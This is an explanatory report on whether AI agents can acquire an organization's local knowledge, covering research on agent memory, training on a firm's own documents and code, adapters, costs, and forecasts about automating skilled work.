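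*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour et al., 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 109 tasks in four settings, each in five random orders. The model's score counted only its first 16 attempts at each task. It then received the results and made another round of attempts. In the most successful version, software kept one successful transcript per task in the context window until the transcripts reached their limit of about 76,000 tokens.

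With memory, the average success rate rose from 28.8% to 49.4%. It rose from 13.4% to 33.4% on a Python project, from 57.7% to 78.2% on a set of simulated apps, and from 15.6% to 53.2% in a simulated laboratory, but only from 28.5% to 32.7% on a database. The average gain is about 30% of the possible improvement, as measured in *Continual Learning Bench*, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.6's 25%, although the models and tasks have little in common.

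The transcripts suggest that the gain on the apps came from the examples in the model's memory. These already showed how to use the apps, so the model almost stopped looking up documentation. It also became less careful on the database, where it increasingly submitted answers without running any query to check them and submitted more wrong answers.

These conditions made learning much easier than it is in a workplace. The model made dozens of attempts at each task and was told after each one whether it had succeeded. The insurer's agent usually gets one attempt, and it gets very little feedback when an engineer rewrites its work without comment.

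Two tests come closer to office work. *CORPGEN* (2026) gave an agent 46 office tasks in one long session. Adding a component that learns from the agent's earlier runs, with feedback from an AI judge, raised the number of completed tasks from two to seven, or from 4.3% to 15.2%.

The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is much larger, with 120 sequences of five assignments written by more than 50 professionals. Each sequence is set in one job, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all assignments and completed 23.3% of the sequences. Feedback and a second try after a failure raised the typical system's score by 5.3 points.

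All the agents kept their memory, so the results do not show how much of their success came from experience. The best system's two scores allow a rough check. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would complete about 23% of the sequences and pass about 45% of all assignments. The actual scores are close to these, so there is no obvious sign of learning in the later assignments. Those assignments may be harder, however, which would hide any learning.

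### Histories of real projects

*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agent memory on the histories of open-source projects. For each task, the researchers collected earlier changes to the same project, and engineers checked which ones were relevant. Claude Code, running the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, worked through the earlier changes in order while a memory system took notes, then attempted the task. The researchers blocked sites that might hold the answers. Without any memory, the agent solved 73% of the tasks with those sites blocked, compared with 93% with open web access, when it often found the published fix.

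The experiment covered 133 tasks that the agent usually failed without memory and 50 that it usually solved. On the hard tasks, the agent's success rate was 35.3% without memory. Across five memory systems, it averaged 39.9% when the recorded history was all relevant and 38.8% when the history also contained unrelated work, as a real one would. On the easy tasks, the rate was 94.0% without memory, 94.9% with relevant history, and 93.5% with mixed history. If the 50 easy tasks are typical of the 211 that the agent could usually solve, memory raised its overall success rate by about two points with relevant history and about one point with mixed history.

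Most of the losses came from applying old lessons in the wrong place. Chen and colleagues read the failed attempts and found 115 in which memory had visibly misled the agent. Most often, the agent applied an earlier fix to the wrong component or stage, sometimes after it had already found the right files. At the insurer, an agent that had learned to round refunds as the old contract requires might do the same for a client who never had such a contract.

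Giving the agent complete transcripts of its earlier work cut the number of steps by about 34%, far more than any of the memory systems did. The transcripts include failed attempts and the order of the agent's actions, which summaries tend to omit. But on the hard tasks, the agent had to read 2.5 to 5 times as much text and succeeded no more often than with the better memory systems.

*VibeMemBench* (2026) was designed to favor memory. It uses 111 tasks on which a lesson from the same project's history had already helped one model. Given the same lessons, four of five other models scored 1.1 to 4.5 points higher and the fifth showed no change, though all the differences could be due to chance. Irrelevant everyday sentences lowered scores by 0.7 to 3.4 points, so the gains did not come merely from extra text. But when four existing memory systems had to draw lessons from the history and find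 the useful ones themselves, 11 of 12 combinations of system and model did no better than the model without memory.

VibeMemBench found that a record that helps a weak model can hurt a strong one. *REM* (2026) similarly reports that memory helped models of middling ability but lowered the strongest models' scores by several points, although it ran each condition only once. One explanation is that a strong model can work out from the code what a weaker one needs to read in a note, so the note only distracts it. This would not apply to the approved login module, because nothing in the code showed which module was approved. Better models may therefore need less help from memory with facts they can find themselves, but just as much with unwritten decisions.

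### Memory from somewhere else

Mirtaheri and colleagues came closest to running the foreign-memory test. They took the memory an agent had built up in each of four settings and gave it to the original model in the other three. Memory from each of the other three settings improved the model's results on the Python project and worsened them on the apps.

Experience from elsewhere can therefore help or hurt depending on where the agent uses it. The researchers did not identify the cause. Many attempts on the Python project had run out of turns before submitting anything, and perhaps a weak model can learn how to finish from any record of finished work. The apps have their own commands, so examples from elsewhere may have misled the model.

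The experiment can't measure how much of the gain comes from local experience. When the researchers tested a memory in its own setting, they used only tasks the agent had already practiced, which exaggerates the value of that experience. They also used a single task order, and the agents had been updating their weights while collecting the memories.

Lessons from one kind of work can hurt an agent's performance on another, even within programming. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), an agent repaired code over 12 rounds, with several families of tasks recurring. Across 27 randomly ordered sequences, storing lessons separately for each family raised average performance by 0.055 compared with never updating the memory, while storing them all in one memory lowered it by 0.008. The insurer may therefore need separate memories for billing and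 claims.

*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) moved memories between six kinds of coding tests and found that general insights helped more on average than other types of memory. Insights are probably the easiest part of experience to pool, and they are less local than transcripts.

### Code that agents extend themselves

The code an agent writes also affects its later work. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) measures this with 36 programming problems whose requirements change in stages (196 in total), so the agent must keep extending its own solution. None of the 15 agents solved a whole problem, and the best passed 14.8% of the stages.

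The benchmark tracks two kinds of decay: the concentration of complexity in a few places and redundant code. Complexity became more concentrated in 77% of the sequences, and redundancy grew in 75.5%. Compared with 473 open-source projects written by people, the agents' code was 2.3 times as wordy and twice as decayed. The human projects also declined less often and by less. However, open-source projects that people still maintain may be better than average.

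Telling the agents to write clean code reduced the initial problems by up to a third but did not slow the decline. An engineer who stays with a codebase has to deal with the problems her own shortcuts cause, and may learn from them. The agents seem to have kept taking shortcuts even as these made their later work harder. The benchmark did not give them a long-term memory. Adding one might help, but it would have to store lessons about their own habits as well as the project.

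### The saxophone and the notes

In a 2026 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel repeats his example of saxophone students who pass notes to one another. He concludes that AI systems restricted to writing notes between sessions cannot do whole jobs as competently as people, because at some point the experience has to go "into the brain". *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues instead that long context windows, short memories and detailed documentation can replace weight updates for most practical purposes.

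The experiments contradict the strongest reading of the example. A student who reads about breath control still has to train her lips and lungs, but a model that reads a transcript of successful commands can often issue similar ones immediately, and it already has years' worth of general skill. The small model in the simulated laboratory more than tripled its success rate with no change to its weights, and one note was enough to convey a fact like which login module was approved.

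But Patel's students have notes rather than transcripts, and notes did worse in *Continual Learning Bench*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4% with its full history and 18.2% with a notepad, while GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history and 7.8% with a notepad. Keeping every transcript soon becomes impossible, though. In the version that replaced old transcripts with new ones, the small model's allowance held only about six of the 21 earlier tasks on the Python project.

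According to the forum post, models write poor notes because they have had little training in judging what a fresh copy would not already know. The post proposes having a new copy use the notes on similar and dissimilar tasks, then rewarding the model that wrote them for the combined score, with a penalty for length. The post's writer had not tested the proposal. It would reward notes that are useful locally and do not interfere with other work, a skill the memory systems in MemDev-Bench lacked.

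The post also estimates how long an agent could keep adding notes before running out of room. If the agent reserves half of a million-token context window for work and adds 1,000 tokens of notes per task, then at ten tasks a day the notes would fill the other half in 50 days. By then a better model might be available to shorten them, and most details could move to files that the agent opens only when necessary.

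That may be enough storage, but nobody has shown that the notes would be very useful after 50 days. The longest sequence in *Continual Learning Bench* had 90 steps, and most of the others in these experiments had a few dozen or fewer. Patel's argument is about months of work. If he is right, an agent that relies on notes should stop improving well before an employee does, but these sequences are too short to show when either would stop.

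### What developers have released

By late 2026, the main memory features in developers' products still worked by saving and reloading text. Claude stores information from past chats in a separate database and consults it as it would a linked page, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. ChatGPT saves short memories in a similar way. Claude Code can write notes to its own folder, and both it and Codex summarize long conversations automatically.

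Some researchers had expected more progress, including Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, who predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Google had published designs for models that keep updating some of their weights during use, but the computer scientist Bing Liu told the publication Transformer that these designs probably only make models forget a little less.

Developers do not seem to have published how their agents' results change over months of use at one customer. Patel offers indirect evidence, saying that he can start a software project with Codex and finish it with Claude Code, whereas replacing an employee who had spent months on the project would be disruptive. If agents learned an organization as well as employees do, customers should find switching agents similarly disruptive.

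We would also expect switching to be cheap if the agents' notes were valuable but portable. The insurer owns its instruction files, skill files and whatever its agents have saved as plain text, so it could give them all to another developer's agent the same afternoon. It couldn't transfer lessons stored in a model's weights this way.

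## Can a model be trained on one organization's own data?

Lessons stored in a model's weights would be harder to move than notes, but they might include skills that are hard to teach through notes, as Patel's saxophone example suggests. Storing lessons this way requires training a model on the insurer's data.

### What the insurer would have to supply

The simplest route is continued pretraining, which resumes the process that produced the model and needs only documents from the insurer. The model predicts each next token in the insurer's wiki, contracts and tickets, and training adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely.

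Supervised fine-tuning needs examples that pair a request with a good response. For an agent, the response is a whole session, including the files it opened, the commands it ran and the edits it made. The insurer has few such examples. Six engineers who each finish five tasks a week complete about 1,500 a year, and most of the records omit the steps between the request and the finished change.

With so few examples, adding more helps more than selecting the best ones. Han (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, trained a small coding model on 500, 1,000 or 2,000 agent sessions and measured its error in predicting the steps of unseen sessions. Going from 500 to 1,000 sessions cut the error by about 12.7%. Choosing the best sessions instead of random ones cut it by less than 1% at those sizes and by 3.6% at 2,000. Prediction error is only a stand-in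 for ability, used because models this small solve almost no real tasks.

Reinforcement learning needs tasks that software can score. The insurer would restore its code to the state before some past change, let the model attempt the change many times, run the tests, and reinforce whatever led to a pass. The model could then learn from its own mistakes instead of copying people. But this way it can't learn anything the tests don't check, such as the team's habit of not releasing at the end of a quarter.

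In all three routes, the trainer can either change every weight or train only an adapter. The usual kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A model keeps its weights in large tables. LoRA leaves a table W alone and adds the product of two narrow tables, so the model computes with

W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With 16 columns in B and 16 rows in A, the adapter holds 131,072, less than 1% as many. According to the survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a variant that also rounds the main weights can train a model with 65 billion weights on one consumer graphics card.

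### Why a few documents teach so little

Continued pretraining alone barely works on a small collection of documents. *KItCAT* (2026) describes training Mistral-7B, a small open model, on four collections and then asking it questions about them without the documents. It answered 17.6% correctly on average, and 13.6% on the collection describing 24 fictitious companies, which could not have been in its earlier training data.

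*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) attributes the difficulty to how rarely each fact appears in an organization's documents. Models need to see a fact in hundreds or thousands of different forms to learn it, and famous facts appear in that many forms on the internet. The insurer's wiki might say only once that the compliance lead approves changes to the claims form. After training, the model might finish that sentence correctly but fail when asked who approves changes to the claims form. Researchers call this failure to learn a relation in both directions the reversal curse.

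Training repeatedly on the same page doesn't solve the problem. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, trained a small add-on to predict the text of financial documents until it could reproduce them almost perfectly, but it did badly on questions that required anything other than recitation.

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also make it less reliable about other things. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on questions and answers and varied how many of the answers were new to it. The model learned the new facts much more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as if they were true, increased linearly. They concluded that models get most of their facts from pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use those facts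 more efficiently.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarizes two later findings that help explain the effect. Names a model has just learned become more likely to appear in unrelated answers, so a model trained on the insurer's contracts might mention a client who has nothing to do with the question. And when a fine-tuned model is given a question it can't answer, it imitates the style of the unfamiliar examples in its training data. If those examples all gave confident answers, it will probably answer confidently too. The insurer could perhaps use this by including examples where the right response is to ask compliance.

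### Restating the documents many times

When a model needs to see a fact in many forms, another model can write them. Yang and colleagues tested this on 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. For each one, they had GPT-4 list the important people, places and concepts, then write new passages explaining how two or three of these relate in the text. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times the length of the originals. They trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on the new text, mixed with ordinary web text to protect its general abilities.

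They tested it with 4,609 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and compared it with the same model using retrieval:

| Model | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no documents | 39.5% |
| Llama 3 8B trained on the synthetic text | 56.2% |
| Llama 3 8B with retrieval | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B trained on the synthetic text, with retrieval | 62.6% |
| GPT-4, no documents | 51.3% |
| GPT-4 given the right document | 86.1% |

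Training achieved 80% of the gain from retrieval, and combining the two worked slightly better than retrieval alone. Training on the original documents instead made the model worse. Training on repeated paraphrases of them helped a little, but adding more soon stopped helping, so the variety of the new text seems to matter more than its length.

Retrieval found the right article more than 99% of the time because every question named it. The insurer's search would fail more often, which would make trained knowledge more valuable there. But the last row of the table favors retrieval, since a stronger model given the right document was far more accurate than training made the small model.

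Yang and colleagues also model why rewriting helps when it adds no facts. Suppose a contract connects a client to a rounding rule and a ticket connects the rounding rule to a piece of code. A model trained on these documents may learn both connections and miss the third, between the client and the code. A synthetic passage can state it outright. If the model knows only what its training text states, the share of connections it knows after t synthetic passages is roughly

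p + C(1 − Σ μ<sub>k</sub>(1 − a<sub>k</sub>)<sup>t</sup>)

Here p is the small share that the documents state directly, C is the share that follows by linking statements together, μ<sub>k</sub> is the fraction of those connections that belong to type k, and a<sub>k</sub> is the chance that a given passage supplies a connection of that type. Suppose half the connections have a chance of 0.1 and half have a chance of 0.001. The model then learns about 33% of them after 10 passages, 55% after 100 and 82% after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in text adds roughly the same amount until the model has learned all the connections, much as accuracy rose in the experiment.

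The limit C means this method can't teach a model anything that the insurer's documents, taken together, don't state or imply. If only the colleague on leave knows why a rule exists, the model won't learn the reason from a billion tokens restating those documents.

### Better study material and more of it

A model can also learn to write its own training data. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), researchers did this with Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, using a method they call SEAL. The model read a short encyclopedia passage and listed its implications. The researchers trained an adapter on the list, then tested the model on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. They used its score as the reward for reinforcement learning, so the model learned to write lists that were more useful for training.

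| Training material | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own lists | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and lists by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The small model learned to teach itself about as well as a much stronger model could teach it. It still failed more than half the questions, though it could understand the passages when it was able to read them. To train SEAL itself, the insurer would also have to write questions with known answers for each passage.

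SEAL used five lists per passage, which may have been too few. *SPA* (2026) reports 58.2% on questions from the same source with five samples per passage and a higher score with 27, and it used up to 3,200. *DKL* (2026) reports a method that needs much less synthetic data, since an eightfold increase improved it by only 2.24%, while a rival method gained more than 10%.

Others have now used training to beat retrieval on the articles that Yang and colleagues used. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) found that existing training recipes could not beat retrieval, even with up to 700 million synthetic tokens written by a much stronger model. Combining synthetic documents with synthetic questions and answers produced a relative gain of 4.4% over retrieval, which would raise a score of 60% to about 63%.

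Eyuboglu and colleagues leave the model's weights unchanged. When a model reads a document, it builds up working data for every token, as Patel described in comparing context with weights. Eyuboglu's team trains a much smaller block of working data, called a cartridge, to stand in for the document. The model first generates questions and answers about the text, a few pages at a time. Training then adjusts the cartridge until the model predicts the same next words with the cartridge as with those pages in its context.

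In tests by their developers, cartridges matched the results of reading the full text while using 38.6 times less memory. In one case, a model with a 128,000-token window learned to translate from Kalamang, a language with few written sources, using a 484,000-token textbook. It translated better than it did after reading the first 130,000 tokens and about as well as after reading a 60,000-token version that people had prepared for the task.

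Training one cartridge took about 30 minutes on eight top-end graphics processors. At $2 per processor-hour, that costs $8. The insurer's 40 million tokens of documents would need about 400 cartridges of 100,000 tokens each, which would cost about $3,200 for a small model. The system would still have to search for the right cartridges for each request, as it would for passages of text, only in larger pieces.

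### A coding agent trained on one codebase

All these methods teach a model what documents contain. An agent also needs to use what it knows, and *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether training on one codebase helps it do that. The researchers work mainly at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research nonprofit.

Most training data for coding agents depends on tests that show whether a change works. Shen and colleagues generate data without any:

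1. They pick a function in the codebase at random and tell a strong model, the teacher, that it has a certain kind of problem, chosen from a list of 51.
2. The teacher explores the code and makes a change.
3. The teacher writes a description of the change, as if someone had requested it.
4. The teacher starts again with only the description and tries to reproduce the change.
5. Software compares the two changes line by line and keeps the second attempt if it contains at least half the lines of the first.
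6. A smaller model, the student, trains on the saved sessions.

The teacher was GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion weights, and the student was Qwen 3-32B, with 32 billion. A separate copy of the student trained on 8,000 sessions from each of three large Python projects: Django, Sympy and Sphinx. The researchers then tested each copy on real bug reports from its project in SWE-bench Verified, with a context limit of 32,000 tokens.

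| Project (number of tasks) | Student trained on the project | Teacher | Student trained on 10,000 general sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django (231) | 52.2% | 51.2% | 45.6% |
| Sympy (75) | 51.1% | 48.9% | 48.9% |
| Sphinx (44) | 37.1% | 43.5% | not reported |

In their Django experiments, Shen and colleagues also varied the share of training sessions that came from Django itself, and a larger share gave better results throughout. A student trained only on Django sessions matched the teacher with about 8,000 of them, while one trained only on sessions from other projects had not matched it with 16,000. The advantage of local over general data, about 6.6 points on Django, is the firmest result here. The student's lead over its teacher is within the margin of error, as the researchers acknowledge.

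The results on the other two projects are less encouraging. On Sympy, general training did as well as the teacher, and local training added only about two points. On Sphinx, the student fell short of the teacher, though the estimate is very rough because there were only 44 tasks.

The scores also depend on which sessions the researchers left out. For Django and Sympy, they dropped some sessions with changes longer than 40 lines, and for Sphinx they also dropped sessions with long tool outputs. These filters gave the best score for each project, apparently on the same tasks used for the reported scores. Without them, the students scored 49.9%, 46.7% and 32.3%, below the teacher on all three projects. An insurer without a set of test tasks would have no way to find the right filter.

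With a 64,000-token limit, the teacher led on all three projects, by 2 points on Django, 8 on Sympy and 13 on Sphinx. One reason is that the students had trained only on sessions of up to 32,000 tokens. A model with a larger context window may also be able to read code that the student had to memorize. If so, part of the benefit of local training will disappear as context windows grow.

### Cost, and the comparison with frontier models

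Specializing a student cost about $1,300 per project, including generating the sessions. Shen and colleagues calculate that two earlier efforts spent $9,202 and $18,360 on reinforcement learning for general coding agents of the same size. The Decoder's *Allen AI's SERA brings open coding agents to private repos* gives a range of $400 to $12,000 for SERA's general version, depending on the model quality the buyer wants. All of these amounts are small compared with an engineer's salary.

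It is unclear whether the gain holds against the best current models. Shen and colleagues argue that a small specialized model can outperform frontier systems on a team's own code, but they compared their specialized students only with the teacher and with Devstral-Small-2, an open model of similar size. Han puts frontier models above 70% on SWE-bench Verified as a whole, where SERA's best general version scored 54.2%. Scale Labs reports that Claude Opus 5 now solves nearly every task in a different set of public coding problems.

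Even within the same model family, upgrading helped more than specializing. The larger GLM-4.6 scored 60.8% on the full benchmark, about ten points above GLM-4.5-Air. Because the student models learn by copying a teacher, Shen and colleagues expect them to exceed it only slightly. After that, they expect money to be better spent on a stronger teacher than on more data.

Nobody has yet shown the equivalent gain for a frontier model trained on one firm's code. It could be smaller, because a better model gets more out of reading the code, or larger, because a better model might learn more from each session.

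The experiment also used public code (Django, Sympy and Sphinx), which Qwen had probably seen before, although Ai2's newsletter (2026) describes a small model "tailored to your private data". Shen and colleagues say this may have biased their results and that they had no private test to check whether it did. Prior exposure could have made local training look more effective if the sessions refreshed half-learned knowledge, or less effective if little remained to learn.

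The sessions also contain only what a teacher could work out from the code. A student trained on sessions from the insurer's billing system would learn where the refund calculation is and which functions call it. It would not learn why some premiums round the wrong way, and the teacher might well mistake the rounding for a bug and change it in several sessions.

### Adapters from a single reading

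Training each adapter separately takes time, and the code changes while the training runs. A newer approach trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to read a document and generate the adapter. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes one that does this in a single pass. The compute-intensive training happens once, on many documents, and the network then generates adapters for new ones.

*Code2LoRA* (2026) applies the idea to 604 Python projects. The task was to fill in a missing check in a test, such as the value a function should return. Its generated adapters got 63.8% exactly right in projects outside the training set and 66.2% in projects from it, matching adapters trained separately for each project. A second version updates the adapter after every change to the code. It scored 60.3% on changing projects, 5.2 points better than one adapter shared by all projects.

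These results combine pooled and local data. The hypernetwork learns how to learn a project by training on many projects, and the project itself supplies the content. The 5.2 points roughly measure what a shared update misses on this task. But filling in one line of a test is much easier than changing a billing system, and the missing line can often be worked out from elsewhere in the project.

*Internalizer* (2026) extends the approach to an open DeepSeek model with 284 billion weights, twenty times larger than any earlier target. After reading a document of up to 4,096 tokens, the model predicted the document's next token correctly 84.9% of the time without the document in view, about 22 points better than before. This tests recitation, which plain training can also teach, so the result is weak evidence of whether the model could use what it had read.

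Storing an adapter for every document becomes unmanageable as documents accumulate. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that adapters generated by hypernetworks resemble one another more than separately trained adapters do. Merging them before the last generation step worked better than merging the finished adapters, and the result was still the size of one adapter.

### Keeping a trained model current

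When the insurer changes its refund rule, somebody can correct the wiki page in a minute, but a model trained on synthetic text may have seen the old rule hundreds of times in different words. The insurer would need to train the model on enough restatements of the new rule to outweigh the old ones, or retrain from the original model. Yang, Band and colleagues, and Eyuboglu and colleagues, tested only fixed collections of documents, so their results do not show how well a model replaces a fact it has learned.

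Retraining a SERA student every month would cost about $15,600 a year for one codebase. That price is affordable, but monthly retraining is too slow for facts that change within days. Any firm that trains a model would still need retrieval for recent facts, and *Synthetic continued pretraining* suggests that training and retrieval work well together.

Each round of training can also degrade a model's existing knowledge. When the SEAL researchers trained a model on a series of passages, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that larger LoRA adapters reduced a model's score on a general knowledge test from 54.7% to 45.3%. With cartridges, which do not change the model's weights, the score fell only to 54.3%. Mixing general text into the training data, as Yang, Band and colleagues did, reduces the damage but makes training more expensive.

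Access rights are harder to enforce in a model's weights than in a retrieval system, which can hide a contract from an engineer who isn't allowed to read it. If the insurer trains an adapter on the contract, anyone who uses the adapter may be able to extract the contents, and the model can't reliably determine who is allowed to see them. Deleting the contract later doesn't remove what the model learned from it.

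The insurer could train separate adapters for claims, legal and the software team, and load only those trained on data that each person is allowed to see. Cartridges might suit this, because Eyuboglu and colleagues loaded two that they had trained separately, one on a Pepsi annual report and one on AMD's, and got sensible answers to questions about both. But permissions rarely follow departments so neatly, and each additional group requires another round of training and testing.

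The last recurring cost is retraining when the base model changes. An adapter fits only the weights it was trained with, so it can't be reused with a new base model. If new models come out every few months, a firm must either repeat its training each time or stay on an old model, which may do worse with local training than the new one does without it. *Internalizer* reduces this cost for hypernetworks by sharing most of the network across base models and refitting only thin layers at each end.

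### Serving one customer's weights

A firm with its own full set of weights also pays more to run them. Each time a model produces a token, the processors read the weights from memory, which takes about as long for one user as for many. Providers therefore run many requests through the same weights at once. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay on continual learning, Patel roughly estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when generating more than 2,400 sequences at a time. A single user with private weights might pay more than 100 times as much for the same computation.

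If the insurer's agents spend half their time generating text and the rest waiting for tests and searches, the insurer would need about 4,800 agents working at once to reach 2,400 simultaneous sequences. A large bank might manage this during office hours, but a mid-sized insurer would not.

Patel's estimate applies to full copies of a large model. Adapters largely avoid the problem, because customers can share the main weights in one batch while the server adds each customer's small correction. Eyuboglu and colleagues note that this requires special serving software, whereas a cartridge loads like any saved context. Small models avoid the problem because they cost relatively little to run even if they sit idle most of the time. SERA runs on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which costs about $17,500 a year at $2 an hour.

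It is unclear whether adapters can hold enough of an organization's knowledge. Patel expects economies of scale only if a company's knowledge requires changes to the full weights. Larger adapters have caused losses in general knowledge, which suggests that their capacity has limits. But the adapters in *Code2LoRA* captured enough of each project to outperform a shared adapter.

### What firms can buy

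By 2026, firms could pay the developers of some frontier models to customize them through adapters, or train open models themselves. Shen and colleagues think paying the developers is often impractical or too costly for large deployments. For firms that train their own, Ai2 gives away SERA's models, data and code, along with software that lets Claude Code use a SERA model in place of Anthropic's.

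Connecting SERA to Claude Code takes some care. SERA learned to work in one agent program, and small differences in another, such as how it lists folders, can make the model repeatedly check an edit it has already made. Even with the translation software, it sometimes tries to submit its work by calling a tool that doesn't exist in Claude Code.

Measured results from paying customers are much rarer than these offers. Scale AI gives none for its system that learns from staff corrections. Lorica reports that training at Thomson Reuters worsened performance on tasks outside the training, which is consistent with the laboratory results on forgetting. A useful measurement would compare the trained model with the newest general model on recent work from the customer's own firm, with both models using retrieval.

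### Who keeps the lessons

If training on a firm's own sessions becomes valuable, leaving a supplier could be as disruptive as losing an experienced employee. Patel expects AI developers to charge high margins once customers are in this position, as cloud providers do today.

How much the insurer would lose by switching depends on what it kept. With an open model, it owns the adapter, the documents and the training sessions, so it can train a different base model on the same material. Retraining a SERA student would cost about another $1,300 per codebase, and the insurer would also have to check the result. With a closed model, the developer holds the weights, but the insurer could still insist on keeping a full record of the sessions and its engineers' corrections.

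A new supplier could train on those records if its method can use another model's work. SERA trained its student models on a different model's sessions, so this can work, at least for open models. The insurer would lose the most if it let its supplier keep the only copy of the records.

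## What does local knowledge imply for timelines to automating skilled work?

Documents, saved notes and local training can each give an AI agent some of the knowledge it lacks at the insurance company, but each takes money and staff time. Forecasters disagree about whether the knowledge still missing will delay the automation of skilled jobs by months or by a decade.

### Dates for learning on the job

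Patel gave his first dated forecasts in June 2025 on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, as bets he would take at even odds. He forecast that by 2028 an AI system would do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts by email, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. He also forecast that by 2032, in any white-collar work, AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does. For example, after six months an AI video editor would understand his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would.

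Patel was arguing partly against Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic. Bricken had said that even if AI progress stopped, we should expect AI to take over white-collar tasks within five years, because they are so valuable and data on them is so easy to collect. That prediction relies almost entirely on pooled retraining. Patel thought that under those conditions less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear, because models would do many subtasks tolerably but still couldn't build up context at a firm. Both numbers are judgments that neither man supported with a calculation.

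Patel also thinks a short delay could turn into a long one. Developers have been increasing the computing power behind their largest training runs more than fourfold a year, and he doesn't think chips, electricity or money will allow that growth to continue after 2030. Progress would then have to come from better algorithms, so the chance of a breakthrough in any given year would fall. If learning on the job is still unsolved in 2030, he thinks the world could look fairly normal into the 2040s.

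*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* allows another 5 to 10 years for human-level learning on the job, although it expects developers to release something under that name in 2026. It predicts that by 2030 developers will be earning hundreds of billions of dollars a year without having automated all knowledge work.

In his August 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel gives no date, but he changes his account of what happens afterward. In December he had expected rivals to copy any early success within months, so nobody would gain a lasting lead. By August he thought the best model would attract the most use, learn the most from it and pull further ahead. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. Patel argues that under continual learning, such a gap would deprive a developer of four months of experience.

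Kokotajlo, replying to the June 2025 essay, gave even odds that AI would learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028. He agreed with Patel about most other things. His date was four years earlier because he believed AI systems would soon program well enough to speed up AI research, so that an innovation due in 2032 at the normal pace would arrive much earlier. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, was inclined to bet against both of Patel's dates because he expected AI to reach both milestones earlier.

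### Is learning on the job the main limit?

Greenblatt's median date for dramatic change was also about 2032, and he too doubted that AI would replace white-collar workers on a massive scale without further progress. But he thought Patel's example proved little. In his comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he guessed that simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would solve the transcript and clip problems, and that nobody had yet packaged this as an easy product. He thought something other than learning on the job held AI back on most useful tasks. Agents at the time could not match a programmer given three hours, usually because they managed long tasks badly or got confused.

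General ability has improved a great deal since 2025. If it was the main limit then, a growing share of the remaining failures should come from missing local knowledge. The tests on private code don't clearly show this, since the relative gap between public and private scores hardly changed. But those tests came with written requirements, so they didn't test for much of that knowledge.

Greenblatt also gave a reason to expect that AI will automate a lot of work without learning as people do. He estimated that a human lifetime takes perhaps 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations and expected training runs of 10<sup>27</sup> soon, which is about 3,300 lifetimes. A system that learned as much from each experience as the best people do, using as much computation as the brain, would be vastly superhuman after such a run. He therefore expects developers to reach high performance before they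 build such a system, by cruder means such as creating many training tasks and using far more data than any person sees.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues against using human learning as the standard for AI. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he claims that developers only need to keep scaling up their systems to get something indistinguishable from human learning. He compares the industry to aircraft makers who stopped imitating birds. He also thinks AI does not have to replace a worker directly to matter, since firms may prefer tools that make their staff more productive.

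The gains from agent memory in published tests are too uneven to support Lambert's first claim. His second is harder to dismiss, but it addresses a different question from Patel's. An insurer whose six engineers do twice as much work with AI has gained a lot, but it may still employ all six.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defended a similar view in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He argued that models learn from what they read, and that a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read, though he called this learning a little weaker and shorter-term than learning on the job. He thought broad training and long contexts might be enough for what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center", and would at least bring in trillions of dollars. He also saw a good chance that developers would solve continual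 learning within a year or two. Asked when an AI editor would match a human one with six months' experience, he guessed one to three years, at roughly even odds.

Amodei's best evidence was that Claude Code customers seldom complain that it is unfamiliar with their codebase. Patel replied that a codebase is an unusually complete written record, which few other jobs have. Amodei took this as a concession, because it means a model can learn in one reading what takes a new engineer six months. Both points seem right for code. But the scarcity of complaints is weaker evidence than it seems, because engineers who type the missing background into each request may not think of it as a defect, and because Amodei sells the product.

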